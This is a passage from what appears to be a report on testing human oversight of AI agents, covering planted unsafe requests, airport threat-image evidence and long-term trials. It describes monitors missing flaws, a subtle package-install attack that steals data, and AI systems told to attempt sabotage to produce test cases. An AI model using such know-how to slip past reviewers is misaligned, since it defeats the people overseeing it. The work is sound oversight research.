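To test a default, the organisation can pre-select "Approve" on some requests, "Block" on others and nothing on the rest, again at random. The difference in approval rates between the first two groups measures the default's effect, and comparing each with the third shows whether that default raises or lowers approval. Changing the answer should take the same effort in all three.

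It can test training and a new screen together in a factorial experiment, which randomly assigns reviewers to every combination of the two. All four groups judge requests under both descriptions. These unsafe approval rates are invented:

| Reviewers get | Benefit first | Loss first | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Training | 38% | 26% | 12 points |
| New screen | 28% | 22% | 6 points |
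| Both | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

Training cuts the framing shift by 8 points with the old screen but by only 1 point with the new one. An organisation with these results should probably introduce the new screen first, provided legitimate approvals do not fall.

Comparing framing shifts takes many more decisions than measuring one. Detecting a 10-point shift takes about 700 decisions in total. Showing that training reduces the shift by 10 points takes about 2,800, because each shift has its own chance error. Showing that this reduction is 10 points larger on one screen than on the other takes about 11,300. Most organisations should therefore make the unsafe approval rate, averaged over both descriptions, their main measure. Reviewers can't be trained for one request and untrained for the next, so the comparison of training needs the full increase in sample size required when each person makes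 several decisions.

### Planted unsafe requests

A paired test on old cases shows how people review when they know they are being tested. To learn how they review at work, an organisation can plant fake harmful requests in the ordinary queue that do nothing if approved. Afterwards, it tells the reviewer which requests were fake.

If a reviewer catches all 30 planted requests, the 95 per cent upper bound on her miss rate is still about 10 per cent. If her true miss rate is m, her chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when m is 9.5 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 planted requests without a miss.

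Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a test for companies that use AI monitors to decide which agent activity people review. The test is to plant flaws across all agent activity and count how many get past both the monitor and the human reviewers. They report that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

The measured miss rate depends on where the flaws are planted. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 planted flaws, and reviewers stop 80 of those 90 but never see the 10 that the monitor missed. The whole system misses 20 per cent, whereas a test that planted flaws only in the reviewers' queue would give a miss rate of about 11 per cent.

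The planted commands should also vary in how hard they are to spot. Anthropic planted plainly dangerous commands, which test attention more than judgement. In a comment on that study, Willison (2026) describes a subtler attack. A software package's instructions include a step to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. A reviewer who catches every plainly dangerous command might still approve that step.

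Reviewers could learn to recognise the planted test cases rather than the danger, so the organisation should keep some of them out of any training. Apollo Research did this in a pilot test of Anthropic's automated check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and it caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

### Evidence from airport screening

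Many airports routinely use planted threats. Their X-ray systems sometimes project a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years.

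Scores on the fake threats predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well screeners detect real threats, although an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in another data set.

Individual scores took a long time to become dependable. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. It reached 0.7 after about 100 projections per screener, provided that the threats weren't too easy. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for judging groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

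k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 projections and 0.9 requires about 390. The airport aimed to project threats onto 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, the office manager would see about 60 planted requests a year and need 20 months to reach 100. Her employer could estimate the combined miss rate of all its reviewers much sooner than it could rank individual reviewers.

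Unrealistic planted test cases need not distort the measured miss rate much. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 other screeners and found that badly aligned threats were easier to spot. It estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

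Fake approval requests might be easier to recognise than real ones, for instance if they name a folder that doesn't exist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to attempt sabotage in a copy of the working environment, which should produce requests in an agent's own style. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even these tests probably overstate how well people detect real sabotage, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

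### How often to plant requests

Planted test cases also change how people review, because they make targets more common, and people miss common targets less often than rare ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies researchers tried made people better at finding rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

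The bursts also produced more false alarms. In that first study, people became more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cancer cells, found some improvement in recognition too. The benefit wears off within a few dozen cases, so a burst on Monday probably won't help on Friday.

The evidence for planting many targets all the time is weaker. Chen and Howe compared pairs of searchers with single searchers who also saw many planted targets, and the planting raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In the more realistic of two experiments, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve searchers' ability to tell images with a target from those without. The searchers were small groups of young volunteers looking for letters or blurred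 discs, so the result may not apply to professionals.

The type of planted case also matters. In one study that Chen and Howe cite, a water bottle that appeared in 44 per cent of trials didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. Planted deletions may therefore do little to keep reviewers alert to bad payments.

A low, steady rate of planted requests, like the airport's, seems a sensible start for measurement. But if planting raises the harmful share of requests from 2 to 5 per cent, reviewers may catch more than they otherwise would, so an organisation that gets a good result and then stops planting can't assume that the result still holds.

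### Review time, overrides and requests for evidence

An approval log already contains weaker signals of how carefully people review. Someone who approves a long request in two seconds hasn't read it, but a longer review isn't necessarily better. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, searchers with planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds for searchers without them, but they didn't clearly become better at telling images with a target from images without one.

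Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a person's remedy, though a long delay may just reflect a backlog. In one OpenAI incident they describe, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. This delay is worth shortening, but a manager who rewards fast responses may also encourage hasty reviews.

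The override rate, the share of requests that reviewers reject, rises when reviewers become more careful but also when the agent gets worse. A reviewer with a target to meet can also inflate the rate by blocking harmless requests and then approving them when the agent resubmits them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest counting how many planted bad proposals reviewers override, which avoids the ambiguity because all of those proposals should be rejected.

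It is a good sign when a reviewer asks for more evidence about something that could change her decision. She may ask less often because she has stopped caring, or because a better screen already answers her questions. She can also ask often without looking closely, by sending "please confirm" every time. Comparing how often she asks for evidence on planted harmful requests and on harmless ones is more informative than counting how often she asks overall.

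None of these signals can replace a test with known answers, but a sudden change in one is a good reason to run such a test.

This monitoring burdens the people being watched. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Few reviewers of AI agents will see enough planted test cases for such consequences to be fair. An organisation can tell reviewers that it uses planted cases, report results only for the group, and give individual results only to the person concerned. The airport's screeners knew the system was monitoring them, and their scores were still informative.

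### Testing over months

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. The paper separates four effects, which the table applies to an approval screen six months after its introduction. The figures are invented and show changes in the share of harmful requests that reviewers block.

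| Effect | Comparison at six months | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the screen, against never having used it | +10 points |
| Habituation | Six months of use, against first use | −7 points |
| Global | Six months of use, against never having used it | +3 points |
| Skilling | Losing the screen after six months, against never having used it | −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the skilling effect. A single session with new users measures only the immediate effect, so it would show a gain of 10 points when the lasting gain is 3. The negative skilling effect would be evidence of the lost skill that Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

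To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. People are randomly assigned to always have the screen, never have it, or gain or lose it at staggered dates. In any month, the organisation can compare people who have just gained or lost the screen with those who have never had it.

Many trials instead decide at random, for each decision, whether the person gets help. Someone who gets help half the time builds up only half the exposure, so the trial misses part of the change. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, the error in the estimated effect on accuracy eventually approaches

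−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × s

where p is the share of decisions with help, a is how often the algorithm is right, and s is how much full exposure raises people's agreement with it. If p is 0.5, a is 0.9 and s is 0.2, the trial underestimates the gain in accuracy by 8 points.

The same model shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. With these figures, growing agreement with the algorithm eventually raises overall accuracy by 16 points, because the algorithm is usually right. But it lowers accuracy by 20 points when the algorithm is wrong. A long trial therefore has to report results for harmful requests separately too.

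The double wedge needs many decision-makers. In simulations, it estimated the average effect more accurately than the simpler trial only with about 175 or more when s was 0.2, and about 833 or more when s was 0.1. A smaller organisation could give the new screen to a random half of its reviewers and repeat the paired-description test with fresh requests after three and six months. It would see whether the gap between the groups changes, but not whether habituation explains the change.

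Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same and makes one simple recommendation, whereas agents write free text and vendors update them. An organisation can keep the agent constant by using recorded requests from a single version, but its reviewers may be supervising a different version by the sixth month.
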